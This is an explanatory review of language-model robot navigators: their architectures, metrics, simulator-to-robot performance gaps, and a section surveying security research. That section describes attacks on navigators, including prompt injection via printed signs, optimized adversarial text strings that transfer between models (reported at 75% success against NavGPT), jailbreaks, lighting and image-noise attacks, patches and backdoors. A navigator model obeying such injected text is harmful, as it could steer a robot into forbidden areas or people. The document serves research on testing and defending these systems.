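# Security and reliability of language models that steer robots in real environments

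## How a language model steers a robot and how it is scored

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of moving through an unfamiliar place by following a natural-language instruction and using camera images. Robots have steered by camera since the 1980s, mostly with maps. The standard technique, simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), builds a map from sensor readings while tracking the robot's position on it. A planner then computes a path to a chosen coordinate. This works well when someone supplies the coordinate, but a person may instead give a description, such as "go to the chair beside the window". Researchers set up VLN as a research task in 2018 to handle such requests.

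At first, small neural networks trained only for navigation steered the robots. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, and related models that also accept images, for more and more of this work. The navigator is the model together with the software that turns instructions and observations into the robot's next move. A navigator's reliability is how consistently the robot does its task when nobody is trying to make it fail. Its security is how well the robot keeps to its task and its limits when someone is trying to make it fail.

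### One instruction, step by step

In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a wheeled robot an instruction nearly identical to "leave the room and stop by the sink". The robot carries a small computer, a camera on a tripod at a default height of 1.5 metres, and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The model runs on a remote server, which the robot reaches over Wi-Fi.

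The server receives the instruction and a first picture from the robot's camera. In the simplest configuration, the model then outputs one action from a short menu: turn left or right by 15 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. The onboard computer drives the motors until the robot has turned or moved that far, and the camera sends a new picture to the server. The cycle repeats until the model outputs "stop" or the robot runs out of permitted steps.

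If the shortest route to the sink is 8 metres, the forward moves alone come to 32. A bad output early on changes every later picture the model receives, so mistakes can compound, unlike when a model answers separate questions.

The loop also takes time. *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) streamed video from a robot dog to a workstation, which took 0.27 seconds on average to compute four actions. Communication added 0.2 seconds indoors and 1.0 second outdoors. The outdoor commands were therefore based on an image more than a second old, and anyone walking past had moved in the meantime.

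In the formal version, the robot at time step *t* is in a state *s_t*, its true position and heading, which the navigator does not receive directly. What it receives is an observation *o_t*, usually a camera image. With *I* for the instruction and *a_t* for the action, the navigator is a policy

π(*a_t* | *o_≤t*, *I*)

which gives a probability for each possible action, given the instruction and every observation so far. The action changes the state, the new state produces a new observation, and the run ends at some final step *T*. The run is a success if

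dist(*s_T*, *s_target*) < *d_th*

where the threshold *d_th* is typically 3 metres.

The success condition covers only the robot's final position, so a robot that scrapes along a wall and then stops 2 metres from the sink still meets it. The policy depends on both the instruction and the images, and the notation does not give the owner's instruction priority over text in the images, such as a note taped to a door.

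Many navigators learn by imitation. A planner inside a simulator computes the shortest route, and training raises the probability that the model chooses the planner's action at each step. *NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 320,000 training steps this way. It then added 180,000 steps from routes the trained model itself had taken, because a model trained only on the planner's routes has no examples of what to do after leaving one.

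### Three ways to build the navigator

A language model that accepts no images can still navigate if other software describes the scene to it in words. *NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) tests this indoors. At each position, the system takes 24 views, in eight directions and at three tilts. A captioning model describes every view, and GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, condenses the three descriptions for each direction into one sentence. An object detector adds the objects it detects within 3 metres. GPT-4, the larger OpenAI model, receives this text and a summary of the trip so far. It then writes out its reasoning and gives the ID of the next viewpoint.

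If the caption mentions white cabinets but leaves out the sink, GPT-4 cannot find the sink. Zhou and his co-authors identified this loss of information, which occurs when the system turns pictures into words and when it summarizes the history, as the system's bottleneck.

*VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies the text-only design to street photographs of Manhattan. A language model first extracts the landmarks from the instruction. At each step, CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, checks five directions for each landmark, and a template turns the matches into plain sentences about what is on the left or right. The system adds these sentences to a text containing the instruction and all past observations and actions. The language model then predicts the next word from five permitted ones (forward, left, right, turn around, stop), and that word is the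 action. The weak point is again the translation from image to text. A landmark counts as visible if its CLIP score passes a cut-off, and at the looser of two cut-offs that the paper illustrates, the view matched to "Bank of America" showed an HSBC branch.

A monolithic navigator removes the translation step by using one model to map images and an instruction directly to movement commands. NaVid, an early example, takes the instruction and video from one ordinary camera, without a depth sensor or a map. It outputs a phrase such as "move forward 75 cm", and a few lines of pattern-matching code extract the type of movement and the amount. To keep long videos manageable, Zhang and colleagues represent the general content of the current frame with 64 tokens (the units of a model's input) and that of each earlier frame with only 4, which preserves a coarse record of the past.

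Later monolithic systems differ mostly in how they store the robot's history. StreamVLN keeps a window of recent exchanges in full and removes image patches from older frames when they repeat the same spot in space. *JanusVLN* (2025) keeps two compact memories, one for what things are and one for where they are. Its real-world demonstrations include finding the stool beside an orange cabinet.

Translating images into words appears to make navigation less successful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced NaVid's video history with written descriptions in the manner of NavGPT, the success rate in the simulator fell from 37.4% to zero. When they restored the current image and kept only the history in words, the rate was 23.5%. Zhang and colleagues developed NaVid, so their comparison calls for some caution, though the gap is large. In *NavGPT-2*, the successor to NavGPT, Zhou, Hong and colleagues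 (2024) fed visual content into a language model without changing its weights and added a separate network for choosing actions. Success on a standard indoor benchmark rose from 34% to 72%, according to the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues. Not all of that gain comes from the images, because the new system also trained on navigation data and the old one had not.

In a hierarchical navigator, a model picks waypoints and a separate mapping and control system drives to them. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, built one that runs on a physical robot, and the request for the sink takes a longer path through it:

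1. The LiDAR scan becomes a floor grid of 120 by 120 cells, each 5 centimetres wide, that marks where the robot can drive.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the free cells, by default into ten clusters. The cluster centres become candidate waypoints, minus any that lie too close to an obstacle or to each other.
3. A small model trained for navigation gives each candidate a probability, using a panoramic image and the instruction.
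4. If only one candidate passes a calibrated threshold, the robot goes there. If several pass, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters receives the panorama with the candidates drawn onto it and makes its own choice.
5. If the two models disagree, the software blends their outputs. The large model's weight grows with the number of candidates still in play: 0.3 for three candidates, and never above 0.9.
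6. A SLAM-based controller drives to the chosen point and steers around obstacles on the way.

In a hierarchical navigator, the large model only chooses among a handful of points on the floor that the LiDAR software has already marked as reachable. If it chooses wrongly, the robot heads for the wrong destination but still drives around obstacles on the way. A monolithic navigator has only a parser and a motor controller between the model and the robot's motion, so a wrong output becomes a wrong movement. The hierarchical navigator's controller does not correct a wrong destination, so an attacker can still send the robot to the wrong room.

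Comparisons between the two designs are hard to interpret because the hierarchical robot usually also has better sensors. Wang and colleagues ran both kinds on the same wheeled platform for their survey, but the hierarchical system had a panoramic camera and LiDAR-based mapping, while the monolithic one used a single forward view. They warn that their results do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

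### From jumps between photographs to simulated physics

Most published scores come from simulators, which vary widely. The first VLN benchmark, Room-to-Room (R2R), runs on the Matterport3D simulator, which holds panoramic photographs of real buildings. A graph connects the points where the camera stood. The simulated robot, called the agent, picks a neighbouring point and jumps there instantly. It has no body, so it can't collide with anything. An average route takes about six jumps.

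A continuous version, VLN-CE, moved the same routes into Habitat, a simulator that renders three-dimensional reconstructions of the buildings. The agent travels in small steps and can run into things, but navigation is still easier than in a real building. Wang and colleagues note in the survey that simulators may let an agent slide along an obstacle it has hit, and that they assume perfect knowledge of position and motors that respond at once.

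Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built VLN-PE, a platform that simulates the physics of humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. When they converted 90 Matterport3D buildings for it, they found gaps in the floors where a robot's leg could get stuck. The gaps came from errors in the 3D reconstruction and would not affect a simulated camera that glides above the floor. Volunteers helped to fix them by hand. The team also had to drop every route with stairs because its walking controllers could not handle stairs reliably, which left 1,347 of the 1,839 test routes in one standard set of unfamiliar buildings.

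Scores from different simulators are not interchangeable, even when the instructions come from the same source. In graph-based simulators, agents jump between photographs, and the survey puts the best such result on R2R at 85% success in unfamiliar buildings, close to human performance. CLASH, which its developers report as first on the continuous leaderboard, reached 66%, so the 85% figure does not apply to VLN systems in general.

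### What the scores count

The basic measurement is navigation error (NE), the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the goal, averaged over all runs. The success rate (SR) is the share of runs that end within the threshold distance. Since a robot could score well on SR by wandering through the whole building, researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S_i* · *L_i* / max(*P_i*, *L_i*)

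Here *N* is the number of runs, *S_i* is 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, *L_i* is the length of the shortest route, and *P_i* is the distance the robot covered.

In two example runs towards the sink, the shortest route is 8 metres. In the first, the robot drives 10 metres and stops 1 metre from the sink. In the second, it passes right by the sink and stops 4 metres beyond it. The average navigation error is 2.5 metres and SR is 50%. The first run scores 8/10 = 0.8 and the second scores 0, so SPL, the average of the two, is 0.4, or 40%. The oracle success rate, a more forgiving measure, counts any run that came within 3 metres of the goal at some point, so here it is 100%. A wide gap between oracle success and SR usually means that the navigator has trouble detecting when to stop.

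Collision rate is the share of runs in which the robot hits something. In tests on their physical robot, Wang and colleagues ended a run at the first contact. The NaVid, StreamVLN and CLASH papers do not list collision rate among the metrics for their simulator tests. That is a strange omission for robots meant to share corridors with people, though an understandable one in a simulator, where a collision does no damage. VLN-PE adds two measures for robots with bodies, a fall rate and a stuck rate for runs in which the robot can no longer move.

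The three-metre threshold is also questionable, because in a small flat a robot told to stop once it is out of the door can end up inside the room and still pass. The physical tests in the 2026 survey add a strict success rate, which also requires a human judge to accept the final position as what the instruction asked for. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the rule used, since other groups set different limits. NaVid's success radius is 3 metres in the simulator and 1.5 metres on the real robot, and VELMA counts a run as successful if it ends at the target photograph or one next to it.

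### Terms for attacks

All of these scores describe clean runs, meaning runs with no attack. To assess security, a study first needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access. A stranger who can stick a poster on a wall and an employee who can edit the instruction on the server pose different problems, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

Attacks are either white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses access to the model's internals, such as its weights, to compute how each small change to the input would change the output, while a black-box attack works without that access. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?*, tested both against navigators built on VELMA. They used one model's internals to compute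 a string of text that makes wrong actions more likely when added to the end of the prompt. They then tried strings made for one language model on navigators that ran on another. When a string also works on another model, keeping that model's weights secret protects it less than one might hope.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. For a chatbot, the text might be in a web page or an email. For a robot that navigates by camera, a printed sign in the corridor is enough if the model can read it. The strings that Wen and colleagues computed work differently. An optimization procedure selects them for their effect on the model's output probabilities, whether or not they read as instructions.

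The usual summary number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs that meet the study's own definition of a successful attack. The rate depends heavily on that definition, since one study may count any wrong turn and another only entry into a forbidden area. Navigators also often fail when there is no attack, so an ASR on its own can include failures that the attack did not cause.

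### Five levels of realism

A result about security also depends on where the test took place. The level of realism is a rough scale for this:

| Level | What the model receives | What its output moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Stored photographs | At most, a position on a graph | VELMA on street photographs of Manhattan |
| Simulator | Rendered images | A simulated body | VLN-PE with a simulated humanoid |
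| Real camera frames | Live pictures from a physical camera | Nothing; researchers log the output | Somebody carries the robot's camera down a corridor and records which moves the navigator would make |
| Moving robot on a test site | Live pictures | A physical robot, with researchers present | StreamVLN's robot dog in a hallway, a bedroom and an office |
| Deployed product | Live pictures from everyday use | A robot that customers rely on | A delivery robot at work among hotel guests |

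A higher level on the scale can lack features of a lower one. A simulator with physics runs in a closed loop, where each decision moves the robot and so changes what it sees next, while a test with real camera frames has real light and motion blur but no loop. An attack that changes one decision on a camera frame may have no effect over a whole route if the robot recovers at the next step, or it may do more damage than the single frame suggests, and only a closed-loop test can show which.

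It is also easy to underestimate the gap between a test site and a deployed product. Wang and colleagues ran 200 episodes in ten real places for their survey, and they ask readers to treat such experiments as controlled deployment studies, not as evidence that the robots are ready for open shared spaces.

Street photographs cause the most confusion on this scale because they show a real city. Wen and colleagues chose VELMA as their target because they considered its experimental settings close to real-world environments, and they describe its data as real-world street-view datasets. That description is fair as far as the scenery goes. The test environment, Touchdown, links 29,641 Google Street View panoramas in a graph, and its storefronts and parked trucks are more varied than anything in a typical indoor simulator.

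But no robot moves through this environment. The action "forward" loads the next stored panorama, so the model sees the street only from the points where the camera took pictures. Pedestrians and cars don't move while the model computes. A wrong turn just brings up another photograph, so a mistake can't run a robot into a kerb. Indoor tests on the Matterport3D graph have the same limits, although researchers call that system a simulator.

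The graph also affects the results. In the original Touchdown environment, the software automatically turned the agent towards the nearest outgoing street after each forward step. Schumann and colleagues show a junction where, as a result, the correct action sequence for a right turn was four "forward" actions without a right-turn action. They changed the software so that the actions matched the instructions. Scores from the unmodified environment partly reflect how well a model handles this automatic turning, which does not happen on a physical street.

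Recorded images are still good evidence for some claims. If added text changes the next word that VELMA's language model predicts, it does so whether the street description came from a stored photograph or a live camera, as long as the description is the same. Whether a robot would then have driven into the road depends on its speed, sensors, braking and any control software below the model, none of which Touchdown includes.

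## Why security has been studied less than performance in simulation

In 2024, Wen and colleagues claimed that the security and reliability of language models were "not sufficiently explored", especially in real-world navigation. They wrote that earlier researchers had mostly tried to improve performance under normal conditions. Researchers have since published a series of attacks on navigators in simulators and on recorded images, so that area is no longer unexplored, but attack tests on physical robots are still rare.

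### How the claim has held up

Several papers in this area describe themselves as the first of their kind. Wen and colleagues described their work as the first on the weaknesses of language-model navigators in outdoor urban environments. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025) called *Safety of Embodied Navigation* the first comprehensive study of safety in embodied navigation, a wider field that includes VLN and tasks such as searching for a named object. In January 2026, Liu, He and colleagues wrote in *PINA* that prompt injection against navigators was still "largely unexplored", and presented their own attack as the first systematic investigation.

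These claims are weaker evidence than they look, because authors have a reason to stress novelty and nearly any study is the first if its subject is narrow enough. *PINA* also does not cite Wen and colleagues or *BadNAVer* (2025), which appeared eight months earlier and studied jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) against VLN agents. These omissions do suggest that the field is scattered and that teams do not yet build on each other's results.

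Meanwhile, the attacks have become more varied. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li (2025) raised the failure rates of two VLN models by changing the indoor lighting, in one version by switching lights on or off at critical moments. In *AdvNav*, Li and Jiang (2026) altered a navigator's camera images with noise resembling fog or lens dust, without access to the model's internals. They also review earlier attacks that altered instructions, changed object textures, used adversarial patches (patterns that mislead a vision model) or edited the camera stream directly.

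Much of this work has been done at the lower levels of realism. Li and Jiang ran their attack in 11 indoor scenes from R2R, and Wen and colleagues used street photographs. *BadNAVer* is a partial exception because it also includes a deployment in real environments.

Researchers have used physical robots more to study reliability than security. Wang and colleagues ran navigators on a real robot for their 2026 VLN survey, which ends with four limitations of current systems. The robots are poor at avoiding collisions and judging when to stop, their skills transfer badly from simulation, and their training assumes static surroundings. Any of these can ruin a run without an attack, and Wang and colleagues don't mention attackers when describing them.

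### What the two safety surveys list

Wang, Hu and Mu divide attacks into physical ones, which alter the surroundings, and model-based ones, which target the model itself. Their table of representative attacks has 17 entries from 16 papers, but several of these papers have little to do with robot navigation. One covers clothing patterns that hide people from person detectors, another covers patches for vehicles, and a third covers a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour) in a robot that handles objects. The table also omits at least one attack on a navigator, the 2024 attack by Wen and colleagues.

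The same survey's table of defences has six entries. Two detect or remove adversarial patches in images and were not designed specifically for robots. Three come from papers that also propose attacks. The remaining one combines perception with movement, so the agent can use feedback from its surroundings to counter a patch.

The survey also lists eight evaluation datasets. Judging by their stated domains, four cover navigation, three cover attacks or hazards in driving images and task planning, and one covers general task planning. None combines robot navigation with an attacker. Wang, Hu and Mu add that most studies with numerical results use different datasets or build their own, and lack direct comparisons with other security work. The published numbers therefore don't show which navigator is the most secure.

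*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader survey of over 500 papers, covering robots, self-driving cars and the models behind them. It still calls the safety challenges specific to embodied AI "underexamined". But it also compares itself with nine earlier surveys of embodied AI safety, which suggests the subject is less neglected than that description implies.

Little of that literature covers navigators. The survey's tables on camera perception, cognition and planning contain 29, 13 and 26 attack entries. All 29 perception entries target a component such as an object detector, a tracker or an image encoder. Only four of the other 39 clearly target a navigator that follows language: *PINA*, *BadNAVer*, an attack by Wen and colleagues, and a 2024 attack in which Islam and colleagues misled a CLIP-based system with small changes to its images. The planning table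 also lists 12 defences, but only one, by Wen and colleagues, is listed with a VLN dataset as its test environment.

Li and colleagues describe six benchmarks for testing how robots understand instructions. Several include hazards or safety scores, but by their description, only AGENTSAFE tests agents against jailbreaks.

These counts are rough, partly because some entries in the tables are misplaced. Li and colleagues classify the attack by Wen and colleagues as a black-box jailbreak made of whole sentences, but computing its strings requires access to a model's internals. They also list HRSSM as an attack, although their own text describes it as a method for making models more resilient. A few misplaced entries would not change the overall proportion, though.

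### The likely causes

Researchers have documented several conditions that favour work on performance. None of the papers above tests whether these conditions caused the shortage of security work, so any causal link is an inference, and a much safer one for some conditions than for others.

Leaderboards are the best-documented factor. Wang and colleagues describe VLN research as "largely benchmark-driven and simulation-bound". The nine standard metrics they define measure the robot's final position, its route, or whether it identified the right object. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, June 2026) reports 72.1% success on the continuous version of R2R, and its summary chart marks the best result in each group of benchmarks with a trophy icon. A month later, *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, Mistral, 2026) reported 77.4% with a single camera.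 It compares the model with more than ten others on success, path length and distance from the goal, but reports no adversarial test.

The leaderboard also affects how the navigator learns. After imitation training, Majumdar and colleagues let the model practise in a simulator and gave it a reward at the end of each run:

*r* = −max(2, *d*)

Here *d* is the remaining distance to the goal in metres, measured along a walkable path. A robot that stops 6 metres away gets −6, and one that stops anywhere within 2 metres gets −2, the highest possible reward. The formula has no term for hitting a wall, entering a forbidden room or following a stranger's sign. Training with this reward raised success on R2R by about four points, but it is unlikely to have also taught the model to resist an attacker, since the formula does not reward that.

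Even safety researchers use the same scores. Wang, Hu and Mu write that a safe system should have the highest possible success and path-efficiency scores. This works for an attack that makes the robot lose its way, but not for one that sends it somewhere it should refuse to go. The safe response is then to stay put, which counts as a failure in the success rate. A team that worked on such refusals would not improve its leaderboard ranking and might lower it.

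Security has also been studied less because simulators' standard tasks contain no adversary. The 2026 VLN survey describes about forty datasets without mentioning an attacker in any of them. It also gives a limitation for each of six major simulators, such as poor photorealism or heavy computing requirements, but never lists the lack of an adversary. Most VLN benchmarks assume what Wang and colleagues call a "frozen world", where nothing changes during a run, so nobody can put up a misleading sign after the robot has set off or move the chair that the instruction mentions.

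Simulated environments are fixed by default, but researchers can alter them. Li and Jiang added noise to stored R2R images, and others have changed the textures of simulated objects. In some ways simulators are ideal for testing attacks, since nothing breaks and every run can start from exactly the same point. The lack of an adversary in the default setup therefore helps explain why performance papers have no security results, but not why security researchers so rarely test on physical robots.

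Cost and danger help explain why researchers use simulation instead of real robots. Majumdar and colleagues trained their navigator entirely in simulation, on about 2.4 million routes through 350,000 scenes, which they say avoids "costly real-world data collection". Wang and colleagues ran each of their physical test episodes only once, and they note that collisions on a real robot are hard to avoid and often catastrophic.

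An attack study needs more runs than a performance study, because researchers must compare attacked runs with clean ones and often have to search for an attack that works. Liu and colleagues used 100 R2R instructions to optimize their injected text. If a run on a physical robot took three minutes, trying one candidate text on all 100 would take five hours, not counting the time to carry the robot back to the start. A successful attack may also drive the robot into something or someone. The expense and danger of physical runs are documented. The extra burden on security work is inferred from the number of runs it needs, but the inference is fairly safe.

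Researchers may put off studying security while their robots still fail often without an attack, since an attack can only spoil a task that the robot would otherwise have completed. NavGPT, the text-only indoor navigator that Liu and colleagues attacked, had a success rate weighted by path length (SPL) of 14.3% with GPT-3.5 and 20% with GPT-4 before the attack. With scores that low, it must have failed or taken long detours in most runs. A team would understandably improve such a navigator first, but this motive is a guess, and it fits 2026 less well than 2024. The best simulator scores are now above 70%, although success on physical robots is lower.

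Security researchers also studied other systems. Liu and colleagues note that prompt injection has been actively studied in text and web applications, and much of the work on physical attacks concerns driving. Of the 16 adversarial attacks on planners in the table by Li and colleagues, 13 use driving datasets or driving simulators. Some of that effort might otherwise have gone into navigators, but this is speculation.

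Work on other systems has also helped the study of navigators. Wen and colleagues took their idea from attacks on image recognition, and the four simpler injections that Liu and colleagues used for comparison come from general research on prompt injection. The focus on other systems seems to have delayed security research on robots more than it diverted effort from it, because researchers develop an attack on chatbots or image classifiers and somebody later adapts it to a robot.

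There is less evidence that remote models hold security research back. Some navigators depend on a model that runs on a company's servers. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, CLASH reached its large model through a remote interface, and NavGPT runs on OpenAI's models. If the provider changes the model without notice, nobody can repeat an attack on the same target. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a change. It would also make a performance score just as hard to reproduce. Security work might suffer somewhat more, because a provider has a stronger reason to change a model after a published attack than after a high score. A team can avoid the problem by running a fixed copy of a model on its own server.

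A lack of public incident records is another plausible cause, though this is again mostly an inference. Liu and colleagues argue from the harm an attack could do and cite no case of anyone misleading a navigator in everyday use. There may be no such cases, too few of these robots may be in use for anyone to bother attacking them, or companies may keep incidents to themselves. Without records, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and researchers seeking funding for physical security tests have no incident to cite.

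### Whether capability should come first

There is a reasonable case for leaving security until later. A robot that can't find the sink under normal conditions is unlikely to be deployed in a hotel corridor, where a stranger could mislead it. Designs also change quickly. Majumdar and colleagues beat the best single-camera score by more than ten points within about a month, so a security test of the previous leader would soon have been out of date. Some improvements help with both performance and security. A navigator that copes better with dim rooms will fail less often in ordinary use and should be less affected by Li's lighting attack.

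However, more capable models are not reliably more secure. In tests by Liu and colleagues, NavGPT resisted the three simplest kinds of injected text better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but the optimized text had a 75% success rate against both, by their own measure. NavGPT is only one navigator, and it scored low even without an attack, so the result is weak evidence about robots in general. Still, it doesn't support the hope that a better model alone will solve the problem.

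The main reply is that developers do not wait for security research before deploying their models. Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that hastily using such navigators in the real world, without a comprehensive safety analysis, could create significant risks. Developers have since moved closer to real-world use. Majumdar and colleagues ran the same model weights on two very different robots and say their system suits wheeled, legged and flying machines. The Qwen Team reports that its navigator works on real robots in diverse environments without further training. These are demonstrations, not commercial deployments, but both teams clearly intend their models for wide use.

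Postponing security research is also risky because developers are already making design choices that affect security. Majumdar and colleagues present the lack of depth sensors, LiDAR and extra cameras as an advantage, since a navigator with fewer requirements can run on more robots. This choice is sensible for performance and price, but it leaves the navigator without a second sensor whose data could reveal that a camera image had been manipulated. Their paper does not examine whether this makes the system easier to mislead. If it does, every robot with the same weights and single camera may share the weakness, and adding a sensor to thousands of robots is much harder than adding one to a prototype.

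The argument for improving a robot's capabilities before studying its security is most convincing when only researchers interact with the robot. Once strangers can speak to it or put a sign in front of its camera, its developers need some evidence of how it responds, even if it still gets lost when no one interferes.

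## What is lost between the simulator and the physical robot

Simulator scores are a poor guide to how often a physical robot fails when nobody interferes with it. For their July 2026 survey of vision-and-language navigation, Wang and colleagues at Tongji University ran two leading navigation systems on the same wheeled robot. One had reached the goal in 61% of runs in simulation but did so in 22% on the robot.

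### The Tongji evaluation

The 22% figure is for JanusVLN, a monolithic navigator with a single forward camera. The other system was CLASH, a hierarchical navigator with a panoramic camera and LiDAR. The ten scenes included laboratories, lounges, libraries, cafés, homes and an outdoor garden. Wang and colleagues set ten tasks in each scene, and each system attempted all 100 tasks once, from the same starting points and with identically worded instructions. Neither system had prior knowledge of the scenes.

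| | JanusVLN (monolithic) | CLASH (hierarchical) |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the robot | 22% | 51% |
| Strict success (also stopped in the right place) | 17% | 37% |
| Came within 3 metres of the goal at some point | 27% | 67% |
| Runs with a collision | 51% | 7% |

The two systems were five points apart in simulation and 29 points apart on the robot. The simulator scores come from a standard benchmark rather than virtual copies of the ten scenes, so the tasks differed as well as the surroundings. Of the robot's 100 instructions, 70 described the route step by step, as the benchmark does. Another 20 only stated an intention, such as "I'm feeling tired. Take me to the bed and stop beside it." The remaining 10 asked the robot to turn round and go back to somewhere it had already been.

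CLASH succeeded on 35% of the intention tasks and none of the backtracking tasks, while JanusVLN succeeded on 25% and 20%. Subtracting these runs from the totals leaves CLASH with 44 successes in 70 step-by-step tasks, or 63%, close to its 66% in simulation. CLASH, the hierarchical system, seems to have lost very little by moving to a physical robot on the kind of instruction the benchmark uses, although 70 tasks are a small sample and the real routes may have been easier than the simulated ones. JanusVLN, the monolithic system, succeeded on 15 of the same 70 tasks, or 21%, which is about two-thirds lower than its success rate in simulation.

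Collisions explain much of that loss. The team ended a run at the first contact, which happened in 51 of JanusVLN's 100 runs. If all of those runs count as failures, they make up about two-thirds of its 78 failures. Wang and colleagues blame the narrow view and the model's memory. An obstacle visible from a distance leaves the view as the robot gets close, and the model then treats the space ahead as free. Training may also contribute. The planners that generate training routes look for the shortest path, which passes close to obstacles, so the model gets few examples of keeping a safe distance.

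CLASH collided in only two of the ten scenes. In both, the robot ran into steps below the LiDAR's scanning plane, and the mapping software had marked the area as drivable floor. Neither system did noticeably better in homes than elsewhere, which is surprising because homes dominate the standard simulators.

Wang and colleagues warn that the two systems also differed in sensors and control, so the results in the table can't be attributed to architecture alone. CLASH also stored a graph of the places it had visited, which JanusVLN lacked. JanusVLN often began a run by turning the robot through a full circle, apparently to get the overview that CLASH's camera provides in one image. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the equipment would require running the 100 tasks again with the monolithic navigator on the same LiDAR-based controller.

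Researchers saw a similar pattern before language models took over this work. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet et al., 2023) tested robots that searched real homes for named objects. The end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes, where a modular system with a map reached 90%. The paper attributes the drop to differences between simulated and real images. In the Tongji runs, the robot's contact with objects may have mattered more than the images.

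### Contact rules that hide impossible moves

Many simulators let a robot slide along an obstacle, so a command that would drive a physical robot into a wall can bring the simulated one closer to the goal. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much navigators depend on this sliding rule. It replaces the rule with a strict one, under which a move into an obstacle fails, and keeps everything else the same, including the model weights, the 1,839 test routes and the success radius.

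They define a navigator's sensitivity to the contact rule as

Δ*M* = *M*(permissive) − *M*(strict)

where *M* is any score, such as the success rate. A navigator that never drives into anything would have a difference of zero. The three that they tested did not come close:

| Navigator | Success, permissive | Success, strict | Contacts per 100 steps, permissive | Contacts per 100 steps, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
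| StreamVLN | 57.1% | 30.3% | 22.6 | 67.9 |
| JanusVLN | 58.0% | 24.8% | 25.0 | 77.6 |
| DualVLN | 65.3% | 51.5% | 9.0 | 34.0 |

JanusVLN lost 33 points when only the sliding rule changed. Its strict score of 24.8% is close to the 22% it reached on the Tongji robot. This suggests that much of its loss on the robot was already present in the simulator but hidden by the sliding rule. The match does not prove this, because the two tests differed in other ways. The Tongji team ended each run at the first contact, whereas the simulated robot could keep pushing against a wall until it ran out of steps. The physical tests also involved blurred images and harder instructions. He and colleagues add that a blocked move changes every later image, so the difference between the scores with and without sliding does not show how many successes each collision prevented.

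Kadian and colleagues showed in 2020 that sliding distorts comparisons between simulated and real navigation, a finding that He and colleagues cite. Six years later, many of the scores that developers use to rank their systems still rely on the permissive rule.

He and colleagues also propose a training method called VeSTA as a remedy. They applied it to DualVLN, in which a slower model picks an intermediate goal and a faster one draws a short path towards it. During training, the software tries two candidate paths from the same simulated position under the strict rule. It rewards progress and heavily penalizes collisions and getting stuck. A second network learns to rank candidate paths by the same criteria, and the robot follows the highest-ranked path. After training, the navigator needs only an ordinary camera.

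VeSTA cut DualVLN's contacts from 34.0 to 12.7 per 100 steps. Success rose from 51.5% to 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the appendix shows that the share of runs with no contact fell from 66.6% to 57.6%. VeSTA mostly eliminated the worst runs, in which the robot ground against a wall for more than half of its steps. These fell from 13.4% of runs to 0.3%. On routes where the original DualVLN had touched nothing, the VeSTA version had more contacts and a success rate about five points lower. Under the Tongji rule, where the first contact ends the run, VeSTA might have looked worse than the original.

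The physical trials were more encouraging. He and colleagues ran both versions on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, in a hallway, a bedroom and on routes between rooms. They counted a run as successful only if the robot reached the goal without touching anything. DualVLN succeeded in 33 of 60 runs and VeSTA in 41. Both did worst between rooms, where VeSTA succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. The team acknowledges that with so few runs, the improvement could be chance. The trials also took place with nobody walking around in the test area.

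### Bodies that fall and cameras at the wrong height

Even with a strict contact rule, the simulator still treats the robot as a shape that glides across the floor. VLN-PE, the 2025 platform from Wang and colleagues, also simulates the robot's body. When the team moved navigation models from the standard simulator to VLN-PE, the models' success rate fell by a relative 34%. The bodies were simulated, not real, but this let the researchers change one factor at a time.

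On a simulated humanoid in unfamiliar buildings, NaVid reached the goal in 22.4% of runs and fell over in 8.6%. Two much smaller models fell in 14% and 15% of runs and got stuck in about 4%. Wang and colleagues attribute NaVid's greater stability to the general knowledge in its large model. They did not test this explanation, and other differences between the models could also account for the result.

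Walking lowered the success rate of CMA, one of the smaller models. The team first trained it on images from a robot that moved without a physical controller. CMA succeeded in 21.3% of runs when the test robot also moved this way, but in only 13.5% when the robot had to walk, and the walking robot fell in 25.7% of runs. Training on images from a walking robot raised success to 18.8% and reduced falls to 18.6%. A good part of the loss therefore came from a mismatch between training and use, which developers can correct.

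Camera height had an even larger effect. Standard simulators place the camera at roughly the height of a person's chest, while the camera on the simulated four-legged robot sat about half a metre above the floor. A version of CMA trained in the standard simulator succeeded in only 4.7% of runs with the lower camera. Training on the four-legged robot's own images raised the success rate to 17.0%, and training on a mixture of data from three kinds of robot and the standard simulator raised it to 23.8%. A model's success rate on one robot is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, unless the training covered both.

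### Dark images and faulty sensors

The Tongji robot's camera recorded more motion blur and lens flare than the simulator produces. The evaluation does not show how many runs failed because of this, but experiments in simulation give some idea of the effect. When VLN-PE dimmed the simulated lights from day to night, NaVid's success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, while CMA's fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%. NaVid depends entirely on the colour image, whereas CMA also receives depth readings, which give the distance to each surface.

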